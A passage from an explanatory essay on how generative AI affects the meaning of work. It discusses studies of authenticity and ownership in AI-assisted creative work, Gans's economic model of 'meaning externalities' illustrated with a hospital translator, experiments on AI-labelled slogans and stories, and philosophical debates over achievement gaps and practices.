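| Connection to the work | 5.77 → 4.45 | 5.43 → 4.15 | – |
| Positive emotions | 5.49 → 4.56 | 5.47 → 4.56 | – |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.93 → 4.08 | 4.81 → 4.21 | – |
| Guilt | 1.48 → 2.16 | 1.41 → 1.84 | – |
| Shame | 1.55 → 1.99 | 1.40 → 1.66 | – |
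| Disgust | – | 1.29 → 1.57 | – |
| Love in the work | – | 5.60 → 3.92 | 5.81 → 4.69 |

Authenticity here means feeling like oneself while making something. Connection means how much the work reflects who the person is. It is the closest of these measures to psychological ownership, which Carson and colleagues did not measure directly. They also did not measure enjoyment directly, but the positive emotions they measured included feeling inspired and proud.

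The gaps in authenticity and connection are large. If people's differences follow a bell curve, the results imply that between 70% and 80% of participants felt more authentic when they worked alone. Guilt, shame and disgust all rose reliably, but their averages stayed close to 1, the rating for "very slightly or not at all". In the first study, a broader measure of negative emotions showed no reliable increase.

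### What "It contains love" can explain

The UK study found its widest gap on a measure of love, in which participants rated three statements about each work, including "It contains love". The measure comes from research on handmade goods, which found that buyers prefer such goods partly because they believe the goods contain the maker's love. Carson and colleagues proposed that makers believe something similar about their own work, and that AI-assisted work feels less authentic to them because they see less of their love in it.

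The researchers used a statistical mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in authenticity went along with the gap in love. In the UK study, people rated the love in their AI-assisted work 1.68 points lower on average. For each extra point by which a person's two works differed in love, they differed by about 0.4 points in authenticity. Multiplying the two gives 0.68 points, or about 55% of the 1.24-point authenticity gap. When the analysis also included effort, quality, uniqueness and expensiveness, love still accounted for 0.51 points and effort, the next largest, for 0.16. The third study gave a similar result.

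So ratings of love track ratings of authenticity more closely than ratings of effort or quality do, but this doesn't show that a lack of love *causes* work to feel inauthentic. People rated love and authenticity in the same sitting, and the same correlation could arise in other ways. A woman who felt like herself while writing a poem may for that reason say that it contains love. Or the poem may have mattered to her from the start, which would raise both ratings.

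In the third study, Carson and colleagues tried to settle the matter by changing how much love people saw in work they had made alone. Half of the participants described the parts they had felt passionate about, and half described the parts they had not. This did not reliably change ratings of love, which differed by only 0.33 points between the groups, a difference that could be chance. Ratings of authenticity differed by 0.09. Carson and colleagues suggest that people's love for what they have made may be hard to shift. The result is not evidence against either view, because even if love has the full effect that the mediation implies, a difference of 0.33 points would change authenticity by only about 0.17, which a study of 200 people would probably miss.

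### Different works from the start

A more basic problem affects all three studies. Carson and colleagues call them experiments, but they did not assign anyone to create with or without AI. Participants had decided for themselves, often long before, which works to make with it. A man who wrote his daughter's birthday poem himself and used ChatGPT for a raffle poster would probably report most of the gaps in the table even if AI had no effect on him. Wei and colleagues found this kind of sorting in their own survey, where one respondent contrasted a task they wanted to own with one they would rather not have had to do. A forty-year-old can also choose the best thing she has made without AI in decades, but her AI-assisted work probably dates from the last few years.

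Carson and colleagues relied on people's memories because they doubted that a set task would arouse real feelings of love or authenticity. They also compared the works by type and earnings. Writing and visual art were the most common types both with and without AI, and most people had earned nothing from either. But in the UK study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or do-it-yourself project as their unaided work, while only 25 did so for their AI-assisted work. The categories are also broad, since "writing" covers both a love letter and a product description.

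Adjusting for effort is a stronger check. In the UK study, AI-assisted work still scored lower on authenticity, connection, love and positive emotions after this adjustment, so the difference doesn't seem to arise only because people are fonder of work they put more effort into. The gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared, which makes the study weaker evidence that AI lowers motivation other than by reducing effort. But AI exists largely to save effort, and if it makes a task less interesting by making it easier, the adjustment hides a real effect.

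None of these checks accounts for how much the person cared about the work before starting, which is probably the most important difference. People felt less authentic when AI had played a more central part, but the correlation was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Carson and colleagues infer that almost any use of AI reduces authenticity, but one would also expect a weak correlation if people mostly gave AI the work they cared less about.

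### Assigning people to use ChatGPT

Mei and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 225 students at UK universities either to use ChatGPT or to work without it. The students had ten minutes to describe uses for an imagined printer in 2097 that could print anything. Those with ChatGPT generally proposed more uses, and more varied ones, made fewer language mistakes and finished sooner. But they rated creative writing as less enjoyable and less valuable than they had before the task, while the other group's ratings hardly changed.

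Native English speakers who had used ChatGPT before showed no fall in either rating, though they gained little from it except speed. Mei and colleagues also report changes in enjoyment in two of the other three groups, but these could be due to chance. Each of the four groups had only 53 to 60 people, split between those with ChatGPT and those without, so the study can't establish whether experience protects people from these losses or whether the experienced native speakers noticed less difference.

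In Mei and colleagues' study, 27% of the students in the ChatGPT group left the whole task to ChatGPT and another 47% edited its text, so most contributed little of their own. The researchers did not ask whether the result felt like the students' own work. Better evidence on that question comes from experiments by He, by Draxler and colleagues, and by Lee and colleagues, who found that professionals' sense of ownership fell by nearly 20% when they copied from AI. These experiments make it likely that AI causes some of the gaps in Carson and colleagues' studies, but they do not make it likely that AI causes gaps that large.

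### Doing less, fearing disapproval and feeling dishonest

A copywriter who uses AI may feel that an advertisement isn't hers because she did little of the work, because she worries about what her client would think, or because she believes she is passing off someone else's writing as her own. If her agency tells every client that AI drafts its advertisements, and the clients don't mind, the last two reasons no longer apply. But if she only picked the draft, she still hasn't written the advertisement.

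Of the possible causes of lower ownership, doing less of the work has the best experimental support. In He's study, all the students used AI openly for the same assignment, and they still felt less ownership when they did a smaller share of the work. People also felt no more ownership of the postcards from "Sasha" than of those from an AI. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), other research on AI-assisted writing has found that people feel more ownership when they contribute more.

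The fear of disapproval is well founded. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with nearly 4,000 people in the UK, which found that people think less of those who hand tasks to AI, particularly social tasks such as writing wedding vows. People also rate creative writing lower when they learn that AI produced it, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, which describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. However, the risk of discovery may be low. The University of Michigan describes research in which more than 1,300 people read messages such as an emailed apology. Readers thought worse of the sender when they knew that AI had written the message, but most of those who were told nothing did not suspect it.

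This fear may mainly affect what people admit. It is less clear that it changes how they feel about their work. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents would be careful about mentioning AI and explained, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

Feeling dishonest is a matter of conscience. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which people imagined sending heartfelt messages and expected to feel guiltier if AI had written them, because they would be taking credit for words that were not theirs. In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, Hass distinguishes this guilt from shame, which concerns how other people see us. By that distinction, the guilt in Carson and colleagues' studies reflects conscience and the shame reflects fear of disapproval. In the UK study, guilt and shame each rose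 by less than half a point, while connection to the work fell by 1.28. But half of the authenticity scale measures *in*authenticity, such as feeling that one is wearing a "false-face", so some of the authenticity gap may also be a sense of pretence.

Much of the moral objection seems to be to concealing the use of AI. Students studied by Mei and colleagues rated the moral acceptability of using AI for creative writing at 2.31 out of 5, but at 3.75 if the writer acknowledged it. Using AI also changed their views. Acceptance rose by 0.63 points among students who had to use ChatGPT and fell by 0.73 among those who could not. This may help explain why *Guilt In the Use of Generative AI By University Students* (Dodson and Henniger, 2026) found less guilt among students who used AI more for schoolwork, although guilt may also lead students to avoid AI.

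Being honest about using AI can therefore hurt a person's reputation. If the copywriter tells a client that AI wrote the first draft, she doesn't have to feel guilty, but he may think less of her. If she says nothing, he will probably never suspect it, but she has to accept praise for sentences she knows she didn't write.

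## How a machine that could do the job changes the value of doing it

The losses discussed so far come from letting AI do part of the work. Someone who does all the work herself could still lose something if she knows that a machine could have done it. For example, a hypothetical hospital translator puts discharge instructions into Polish without using AI. Her translations are as good as ever, and patients still rely on them to take the right pills. But she knows that software can now translate just as well, so her patients would understand their instructions even if she called in sick.

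In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models how a machine capable of doing a job could make the work less rewarding, raise the cost of employing people, and even create a market for itself, without doing the job any better than they do.

### Being useful and making a difference

In Gans's model, workers value two things about their work besides pay: producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on their own contribution. If a machine could credibly do the job, the work is just as useful, but workers have a weaker sense that the result depends on them, even if the employer keeps them and never buys the machine.

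According to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a worker's sense of making a difference in Gans's model depends on a "perceived fallback", the value she believes would exist if she did not do the work. Before the software, the translator's patients would have had, without her, a leaflet in English and whatever a bilingual relative could translate. Now they would have a good Polish translation. Her work is worth as much to them as before, but she can credit less of that value to herself.

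Because the fallback is a belief, her loss depends on what she has heard about the machine. She would lose nothing if the software had never been announced, but an exaggerated demonstration, if she believed it, would make her feel replaceable even though no working software existed. Gans therefore separates a machine's technical quality from its salience, which is how prominent it is in people's minds.

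A simple equation shows how this affects pay. The symbols and numbers are an illustration, not Gans's own:

w = R − u − a(V − F)

Here w is the lowest wage the translator will accept, and R is the total reward, in pay and meaning, that she needs to take the job. u is the meaning she gets from being useful. V is the value of her translations, F is the value of the fallback, and a is how much she cares about the difference between V and F.

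Suppose R is 100, u is 10, V is 150, F is 50 and a is 0.2. Making a difference is then worth 0.2 × (150 − 50) = 20 to her, so she will work for 100 − 10 − 20 = 70. If software can match her, F rises to 150, the 20 falls to 0, and she needs 100 − 10 = 90.

If the software were worse and its translations were worth only 100, the hospital might never want them, but her sense of making a difference would still fall from 20 to 10. Better software could turn it negative. If its translations were worth 200, the last term would be 0.2 × (150 − 200) = −10, because she would know that patients get less from her than they could get from the machine. SmarterArticles reports that Gans's model allows for this reversal, and people in some professions where AI now outperforms them may already feel it.

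### Who bears the loss

Suppose the software matches the translator and costs 80. The table shows what could happen next. Her doing the work costs society the 100 she could get elsewhere, minus the value of the meaning she gets from this job.

| Situation | Usefulness | Making a difference | Wage | Her total reward | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software exists | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
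| She stays, and her wage rises to make up the loss | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| She stays, and her wage makes up half the loss | 10 | 0 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| She stays, and her wage does not change | 10 | 0 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| The hospital replaces her with the software | – | – | – | 100, in another job | 80 |

At a wage of 70, she is cheaper than the software. Once she knows about the software, she needs 90, so the hospital buys it instead. Patients get the same translations, but the work now costs society 80 instead of 70. SmarterArticles compares this with what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so automation", in which machines replace people without being much more productive.

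The damage comes from the translator losing her sense of making a difference, not from the hospital's decision. Once she has lost it, keeping her costs society 90, so buying the software limits the loss to 10 instead of 20. A law against buying the software would make matters worse in this example, unless the law also convinced translators that patients depended on them again.

In practice her wage may not rise, either because her contract fixes her pay or because she has no other job to go to. She then goes on working for 70, and her total reward falls to 80. This makes her job safer, because the software costs 80 and she costs only 70. In the example, the hospital keeps her as long as any raise covers less than half of what she has lost, but would replace her if a raise covered all of it.

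If her wage stays at 70, statistics on pay and employment would show no change. This is why Gans concludes that automation can "reduce the value of work before it eliminates jobs." The example also optimistically assumes that the translator can find another job worth 100. If the same software has made translators less valuable everywhere, her job may lose its meaning before she loses the job itself.

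The model also suggests that employers may have more reason to automate tasks that used to be meaningful. Suppose the translator has a colleague who finds the work useful but doesn't care whether it depends on him. He needs to be paid 90 with or without the software. She needed only 70 before the software, but if its translations are worth 200, she now needs 100 (100 − 10 + 10), so the hospital saves more by replacing her than by replacing him. Earlier sections considered whether AI happens to be suited to interesting tasks. Here, an employer would choose to automate such a task because the software has made it unpleasant for workers.

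### Why a developer can profit from the loss

The hospital would have good reason not to develop the software itself. It would have to pay for the invention, and then its translations would cost 80 instead of 70. An outside developer doesn't employ the translators, so it wouldn't have to pay their higher wages.

The developer benefits when the translator needs higher pay. Suppose the software costs 80 to run, before any licence fee. While the translator works for 70, the hospital won't buy the software even if the licence is free. After a public demonstration of the software, she needs 90, so the developer can charge a fee of up to 10. At that fee, the hospital pays 20 more than it used to, the developer receives 10 of that, and society is worse off by the other 10 plus whatever the invention cost. Gans calls this a "meaning externality", where an externality is a cost that someone's decision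 imposes on others.

Gans also finds that improving a machine and publicising it have different effects. If the developer improves the translations by an amount worth 5, it can raise its fee by at least 5. If it spends the money on a more convincing demonstration instead, it may raise the translator's wage, and therefore the fee the developer can charge, without improving the translations. Developers may therefore spend more on publicity than is good for everyone else.

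But demonstrations also have a legitimate use, because a hospital needs to know whether the software works. According to SmarterArticles, Gans counts meaning as a benefit even when it rests on a belief that an honest demonstration would correct. There is reason to doubt that developers should have to protect people's mistaken beliefs about their own importance. But the translator was not mistaken, because her patients did depend on her until the software existed.

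### How often meaning would tip the decision

The lost meaning changes the hospital's decision only if the software costs between 70 and 90. Above 90, the hospital keeps the translator either way. Below 70, it would replace her even if she had lost no meaning, and society would gain even after counting everything she used to get from the job. If the software cost 5, for example, the gain would be 65. AI can often draft a page for far less than a person charges, so lost meaning probably changes few decisions about routine text. It could matter more where checking, legal liability and maintenance make AI almost as expensive as a person.

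The example also exaggerates how much wages depend on meaning. The translator's sense of making a difference is worth 20, or 29% of her wage. De Schouwer and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation of work meaning is worth $214 a month, or 4.7% of pay. *Work meaning and the flexibility puzzle* defines meaning as the ability to do good for one's community or society through work, and estimates its value in the Netherlands at 6.7% to 9.0% of wages for women and 4.5% to 4.8% for men. On De Schouwer and colleagues' figure, a worker who earns $4,550 a month and loses one standard deviation of meaning would need about $4,764 a month to make up for it. The loss would make a machine worth buying only if the machine cost between those two amounts.

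Many employers may not have to raise pay when a job loses meaning. *Work meaning and fair wages* (2025) reports a survey experiment with representative samples of Dutch and German workers, which varied how much a job benefited other people. Only a minority would accept a lower wage for more meaning, and people who cared about fairness were especially unlikely to. Workers who refuse on principle to take less pay for meaningful work may still value the meaning. But because their wages were never reduced for it, their employers may be able to remove it without paying them more to stay, in which case the workers would bear most of the loss.

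### People were already replaceable

One objection is that the hospital could always have hired another translator. Most nurses, teachers and bus drivers also know that somebody else could do their job, and this hasn't removed its meaning.

A machine that can do a worker's job reduces the difference the worker makes in a way that a capable colleague does not. If another translator covers a hospital ward, patients somewhere else wait longer, so each translator still adds one person's work to the world. Translation software can serve every hospital at once without leaving anyone waiting.

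Workers may not think like this. The translator may simply be proud that she helped a frightened patient, no matter who else could have done it. If so, nearly all of her meaning comes from being useful, and the software takes little of it away. The usual survey questions don't show whether workers think this way. De Schouwer and colleagues found that social impact has the largest weight in work meaning, but their question about making a positive impact on society doesn't distinguish being useful from being needed.

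Gans draws on research about industrial robots. SmarterArticles reports that Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2024) combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries with data on robots in their industries. Robots increased by 389% on average between 2005 and 2020, and an increase of that size was associated with a 3.5% fall in how meaningful the average worker found the job. The fall is small relative to the increase, and it includes the effects of working beside robots, which change people's duties. It therefore does not show the effect of a machine merely existing.

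### The same slogans under two names

The experiment by Nikolova and colleagues comes closer, because it varied what people believed about a machine while keeping their own work the same. The researchers ran it in early 2025 in nationally representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants read that many people drink too little water and that they would help choose a slogan for a public health campaign. They rated how meaningful this task seemed, from 1 to 7, and then judged three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness. Everyone saw the same slogans, but a random half read that a marketing professional had written them, while the other half read that AI-powered marketing software had.

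Participants then rated again how meaningful the task was and said how much they trusted the supposed author to write a good slogan. Finally, they could offer their own slogan. Nikolova and colleagues used this to measure voluntary effort, and counted an answer if at least two of the three researchers agreed that it was a real slogan.

They did not predict which way the results would go. People might feel more needed when checking a machine's work, or want to show that they could do better. But they might also think that AI had already done the creative part and left them only a formality.

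| Effect of naming AI as the author | United States | Netherlands | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task meaning (7-point scale) | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.09 |
| People offering their own slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 (not significant) | −4.4 | −3.4 |
| Trust in the author to write a creative slogan (5-point scale) | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Rated creativity of the slogans (5-point scale) | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.09 |

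Telling people that AI had written the slogans lowered task meaning by 0.07 SD in the two countries combined. This effect is very small, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 0.13 SD. An analysis of the second rating of meaning alone, adjusted for the first, gave an effect of 0.05 SD, just short of the usual standard of significance. The task also became less meaningful to people who believed that a professional had written the slogans. Among the Dutch, their ratings fell by 0.47 points, more than six times the additional fall caused by naming AI, so most of the loss of meaning apparently came from reading the three slogans about drinking water, whoever was said to have written them.

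The effect on effort is larger. About 26% of all participants offered a slogan, so a drop of 3.4 percentage points is a 13% reduction. Most of the drop comes from the Dutch sample. The American estimate is close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the Dutch one, and the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

Nikolova and colleagues also tested whether reactions were stronger in some groups, comparing people by age, gender, education, employment and personality. The only clear difference in 28 comparisons was that the AI label reduced task meaning among less conscientious Dutch participants but not among more conscientious ones. Chance alone would produce about one such result in that many comparisons.

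### How far this tests Gans's model

The experiment fits part of Gans's model well, because both groups did the same work and differed only in their beliefs. But the AI had supposedly written the slogans, while the participants' task was to judge them, and nobody suggested that AI could do that too. In the hospital example, this is like telling the translator that AI wrote the English instructions, without suggesting that it could translate them.

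The invitation to write a slogan is a better match because participants had just learned that AI could write one, but the results point away from Gans's explanation. People trusted AI less than a professional to write a good slogan, and rated the same slogans lower when they thought AI had written them. So by their own account, the fallback was worse in the AI group. If people contribute more when their contribution makes more difference, the AI group should have offered more slogans, but it offered fewer.

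Other explanations fit better. Participants may have thought that a campaign that left its slogans to software could not matter much. They may have found it less worthwhile to choose among slogans they considered poor, which is a loss of usefulness rather than of making a difference. Some may dislike AI and have wanted to finish the survey. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that AI may threaten people's sense of being creative, which could also happen even if they don't think the AI is any good.

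By 2025, most participants had probably also heard that chatbots can write slogans. If Gans is right, both groups had already experienced some of the loss before the experiment began, and a label on three slogans could add only a little to it.

In a more direct test, researchers could tell some people that AI could do *their own* task equally well but that nobody would use it, and tell others the same about a colleague. They could then ask separately how useful the work felt and how much it depended on the person doing it, and offer different rates of pay to see who would carry on. If people told about the AI found the work just as useful but wanted more money to do it, that would strongly support Gans's model.

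In Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, Nikolova and colleagues warn that their participants did a short task and never worked with an AI system, and that the results do not show that AI will make work as a whole less meaningful. They also suggest that lower effort might help explain why large productivity gains in experiments have not yet shown up across the economy. People declining to write a slogan without pay is weak evidence for that. An employee who stops volunteering ideas could be costly, but she usually has a salary, as well as a boss and colleagues who would notice.

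### More effort under an AI label

Another experiment found the opposite effect on effort. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people in the United States the first part of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told a random half that AI had written it and let the others assume that Brown had.

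The AI label lowered people's ratings of the story by 0.28 SD. Abel and Johnson then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text, to read the ending. The label made almost no difference to either answer, even among people who said they valued human writing more. Those willing to work for at least a minute read the ending and then transcribed for one minute. In that minute, people who knew AI had written the story typed 19.4% more words.

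This result is compatible with the slogan experiment, because the two measured different kinds of effort. People typed out a text to get the end of a story, not to express themselves. Someone could reasonably doubt that a campaign needs their slogan and still type quickly after agreeing to. Also, only people who wanted to read on did the typing, and the AI label may have changed which people wanted to, even though it did not change how much people would pay on average. Abel and Johnson included the typing mainly to check whether readers of the AI story were secretly dissatisfied, so it is weak evidence that AI makes people work harder. But it does count against any general claim that people put in less effort whenever they learn that AI was involved.

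Workers who fear for their jobs may also work harder for reasons unrelated to meaning. SmarterArticles describes a survey of technology employees in which those who felt more at risk of being replaced by AI were more prone to compulsive overwork and burnout, especially if they found their work meaningful. An employer could therefore see effort hold steady or rise while the work becomes less rewarding.

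### Whether a pay rise makes up for it

A worker whose job loses meaning, for whatever reason, can ask whether higher pay makes up for it. De Schouwer and colleagues price one standard deviation (SD) of work meaning at $214 a month. Suppose a worker earns $4,550 a month. AI makes her more productive, and her employer shares some of the gain by raising her pay by 2%, or $91, but her work meaning falls by 0.5 SD. That loss is worth 0.5 × $214 = $107 a month, so even with the raise she is $16 a month worse off.

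The 0.5 is an assumption. Studies have found losses of roughly this size in some feelings about particular tasks, but they have not established how much meaning a whole job loses when AI arrives. The answer changes a great deal with the size of the loss:

| Assumed loss of work meaning | Value per month | Pay rise needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 SD | $15 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 SD | $107 | 2.4% |
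| 1 SD | $214 | 4.7% |

The first row uses the effect size from the slogan experiment, though that was a fall in the meaning of one small task, not of a job. A 2% raise covers any loss of up to about 0.43 SD. The price is also uncertain. Across the 95% interval around De Schouwer and colleagues' estimate, a loss of 0.5 SD could be worth anywhere from $16 to $200 a month, so the same raise could be generous or far too small.

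The worker may also gain time. The Korean workers surveyed by Suh and Oh reported that AI saved them 3.8% of their working time. At this worker's wage, that time is worth up to $173 a month, which is enough to outweigh the assumed loss if she can spend the time as she likes. If her employer fills it with more work, she may gain only the $91 in pay.

Some people would want much more to leave their job. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India whether they would leave their job in return for a guaranteed income. Most would leave for their current salary, but a fifth of workers would stay even if offered up to 120% of it. For someone earning $4,550 a month, turning down 120% means the job is worth at least $910 a month more to her than its pay, even after subtracting the effort of doing it.

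Workers whom Jacobs classed as intrinsically motivated were particularly likely to refuse, though *What is Work For?* uses the term broadly, to include people who value their job for its purpose or its contribution to society. The question was also hypothetical and was about giving up the job altogether. People may have refused because they would miss their colleagues or routine, which the translator would keep if she stayed at the hospital. For her, the relevant question is how much extra pay she would want for continuing to translate leaflets that the software could translate just as well.

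## Whether people can still achieve something when AI does much of the work

A pay rise might make up for the hospital translator's feeling that patients no longer need her. But some philosophers think work can also lose value in a way that has little to do with feelings. They would say that if software did most of the translating, a good leaflet would no longer be much of an achievement for her, even if she were proud of it.

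### The achievement-gap argument

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm made this argument in 2021. According to *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024), they start from Susan Wolf's theory that a meaningful life requires a person to care about what she does and requires that it be worth doing by some standard besides her own feelings. Achievements help work meet the second requirement.

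Danaher and Nyholm argue that the size of an achievement depends on the value of the result, the person's contribution to it, the effort and time she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. Her contribution must be substantial and not a matter of luck. Someone who becomes rich by buying a winning lottery ticket, for example, has not achieved her wealth, even though she caused it.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation weakens the first three of these. Workers' own tasks produce less of value and demand less of them, and machines eventually "sever the causal connection between human workers and valuable outputs." An achievement gap opens wherever people could once achieve something at work and no longer can. This can happen to people who keep their jobs, and how much they lose depends on their new role. A furniture designer might draw a chair for a machine to build, repair the machine,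 or build a chair that software has designed. If she only builds the chair, she may work hard on a design that isn't hers.

### Testing the premises on a novel

Suppose a novelist spent six years writing her first book alone. For her second, she gives an AI system a plot and notes on the characters, chooses one of its drafts for each scene, and revises it. She finishes in six months, and reviewers like both books equally.

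The premise about value concerns what the worker herself produces, so it can be true even if the novelist's second novel is as good as her first. She used to write every sentence, and now she contributes a plot, some choices and some revisions. Their value depends on how much worse the book would be without them, so this premise largely depends on the one about her contribution. Readers may not notice the difference between the two novels. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?*, a Substack essay, describes a test by the novelist Vauhini Vara, who had an AI model generate passages from her unpublished novel. She sent two of them, with two of her own, to seven readers who knew her work intimately. None identified more than half correctly, which is what guessing would achieve on average, though four excerpts and seven readers can't show much about whole novels.

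Choosing among AI drafts is a large contribution only while many of the drafts are poor. Suppose one draft in ten is very good. A novelist who accepts the first draft of a scene, or picks at random from thirty, gets a very good one 10% of the time. If she always recognises a very good draft, she will get one from the thirty 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), so her success is mostly due to her judgement and not to luck. But if better AI makes nine drafts in ten very good, a random pick succeeds 90% of the time, and her judgement can add at most 10 percentage points. Many drafts may stay poor even as AI improves, though, if a "very good" scene means one that fits the particular book she has in mind, because even an excellent system will often miss until she works out what she wants and explains it.

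In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2026) uses two cases from mathematics to argue that computation can extend the creative use of a field's expertise, but that some approaches involving AI displace it. Similarly, a novelist would extend her expertise if she used AI to keep track of forty characters so that she could attempt a plot too complicated to hold in her head. If she asked it to invent the plot, she would displace some of that expertise, even if she chose well among the results.

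The premise about effort is harder to assess. Six months is much less than six years, but only the difficulty that the result required counts toward the achievement. Copying out the manuscript by hand would take more effort without making the book a greater achievement. If she uses the time she saves to attempt a more ambitious novel, she may find it just as hard as the first.

Automation could also weaken voluntariness, though Danaher and Nyholm do not list it among the things that automation weakens. For example, a writer whose publisher expects a book every six months may have no real choice about using AI.

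The argument is therefore strong against a novelist who accepts whatever the system writes, but much weaker against one who directs it closely. A novelist can't tell which she is just from how much she feels like the author. Participants in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* rated their AI-assisted works as less creative than their unaided ones, but people can overestimate or underestimate how much they contributed.

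### Gaps in one place and gains in another

Scripter replies that Danaher and Nyholm conflate two claims. He accepts the weaker one, that automation may remove some opportunities for achievement. The stronger one, that opportunities for achievement at work will shrink overall, depends on the further premise that automation will eliminate more jobs and tasks in which people can achieve something than it creates. He thinks they haven't established that premise.

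He describes two ways automation could create achievements. In "achievement spread", a machine takes over a subordinate task, which lets less skilled people do better at the main one. If AI helps a doctor in rural West Virginia diagnose cancer as well as specialists in New York do, the specialists lose some of their distinction. But the rural doctor achieves the purpose of diagnosis by saving patients who would have died.

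One objection is that easy cures aren't achievements. Scripter imagines a company selling a technology that lets anyone heal any illness with a touch of the finger, and agrees that its users would achieve little. He thinks AI-assisted medicine is different, at least for now, because doctors still have to do other difficult things, such as operating. This reply becomes weaker as AI takes over more of those tasks. Achievement also depends on who deserves the credit. A doctor who merely passes on an app's diagnosis and recommended treatment has helped to produce a very valuable result, but her own contribution may be small.

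In an "achievement swap", automation frees people for other tasks in which they can achieve something. An economist told Scripter that statistical work once involved many difficult calculations, which software now does. Economists instead spend that time designing statistical models, which is still difficult but more enjoyable. Scripter also cites bank tellers, who gave more financial guidance once machines dispensed the cash.

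Scripter expects achievement spread where the automated task is subordinate, the rest of the job stays challenging, and one person's success doesn't come at another's expense. Medicine meets these conditions much better than fiction does. The sentences are a large part of what readers value in a novel, so writing them isn't just a subordinate task. Novelists also compete for readers' limited time. If AI helps a million more people write a decent novel, most of them will have few readers, and so may some existing novelists. Designing hospital signs is more like medicine, because the signs are there to help patients find the right ward, and clear signs in one hospital don't make those in another worse.

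Scripter doesn't claim that the gains will outweigh the losses, which he considers an empirical question. His reply therefore leaves the strong claim unproven but doesn't refute it.

Scripter also thinks that some apparent achievement gaps are really "autonomy gaps". Danaher and Nyholm's examples include Amazon warehouse workers who follow a route chosen by an algorithm. He doubts that choosing the route was ever much of an achievement, and if physical difficulty is what counts, working fast for a whole shift is as difficult as before. The workers have instead lost control over their work, because the scanner that directs them also lets managers track their speed. One picker said that eight hours could feel like 24. The two problems need different remedies. A manager who thinks that staff lack achievement might offer prizes for the fastest picker, which would do nothing about the surveillance.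 Similarly, an editor who must approve twenty AI-written articles a day at a pace set by software needs more say over her work.

### Practices instead of results

The practice view, a more radical alternative, holds that achievement was never what made work especially meaningful. A person can finish an achievement, such as writing a novel or nursing a patient back to health, but nobody ever finishes a practice such as writing, nursing or teaching. People in a practice also keep revising its goals and standards as they learn from experience. For example, a novelist at fifty may judge her sentences by standards she would not have understood at twenty-five.

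These changing standards keep a practice from becoming repetitive. A person who solves Sudoku puzzles with a fixed set of rules and techniques can improve for a long time, but will eventually master them and can then only solve more puzzles. Philosophers who hold the practice view also argue that finishing something is meaningful because of the practice it belongs to. Completing a novel matters because it is part of writing, and if the novelist realises halfway through that the book is a mistake, abandoning it may be the better way to go on writing.

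Achievement and practice can come apart for people who direct AI, as these invented cases show.

| Person directing AI | On the achievement view | On the practice view |
|---|---|---|
| She orders a novel with one sentence and publishes the first draft | She has achieved almost nothing, even if the book is good | She has hardly taken part in writing |
| She edits AI drafts into a good thriller every month, to a formula that the publisher won't let her change | She achieves a lot, because the work is difficult and depends on her skill | Her work is less meaningful, because nothing she learns can change the goal |
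| She spends years reworking an AI-assisted novel that she never finishes | She has not achieved the novel | Her work may be very meaningful if her ideas about fiction keep developing |

The practice view explains the second case better, because a skilled editor could easily tire of succeeding at somebody else's formula. Its account of the third case is more doubtful. Most novelists would be deeply disappointed never to finish, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong about what matters. One could reasonably hold that both practices and achievements make work meaningful.

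The practice view also comes with an optimistic argument about automation, which is that machines can take over only work whose steps somebody has defined, and the steps in a practice are always open to revision. This fits software that follows written rules, but language models learn from examples and can draft a chapter even though nobody has defined the steps for writing one. A better defence is that people can still take part in writing when a machine can write too. The danger is that employers leave people only the fixed parts of the job, such as checking drafts against a style guide, and give them no say in what counts as a good draft. On this view, the remedy is to give workers more influence over the goals of their work and leave the tasks that really are fixed to machines.

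### Five dimensions and three kinds of creative worker

People get much more from a job than achievement and practice. In *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work*, Montefiore, Formosa and colleagues (2026) use a broader framework of five dimensions: task integrity (doing a whole piece of work), skill cultivation, task significance, autonomy and belonging. They apply it to specialist, embedded and support creatives. In research on the creative industries, these terms usually mean, respectively, people in creative jobs within those industries, people in creative jobs in other industries, and people in other jobs within the creative industries.

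Montefiore and colleagues conclude that generative AI could open creative work to more people and bring scattered tasks together in one job, but could also deskill workers, erode their autonomy and isolate them. They expect creative practice to move from creating to curating, people to be penalized for using AI, and professional careers to become less secure.

These effects need not fall on everyone alike. The examples below are illustrations, not findings.

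| Worker | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrator at an animation studio (specialist) | Task integrity: she can make a short film by herself | Skill cultivation: she corrects backgrounds instead of drawing them |
| Designer at a bank (embedded) | Autonomy: she can try an idea without hiring an agency | Belonging: she no longer works with photographers and writers |
| Scheduler at a publisher (support) | Skill cultivation: she begins to design book covers | Task significance: authors no longer rely on her to keep their books on time |

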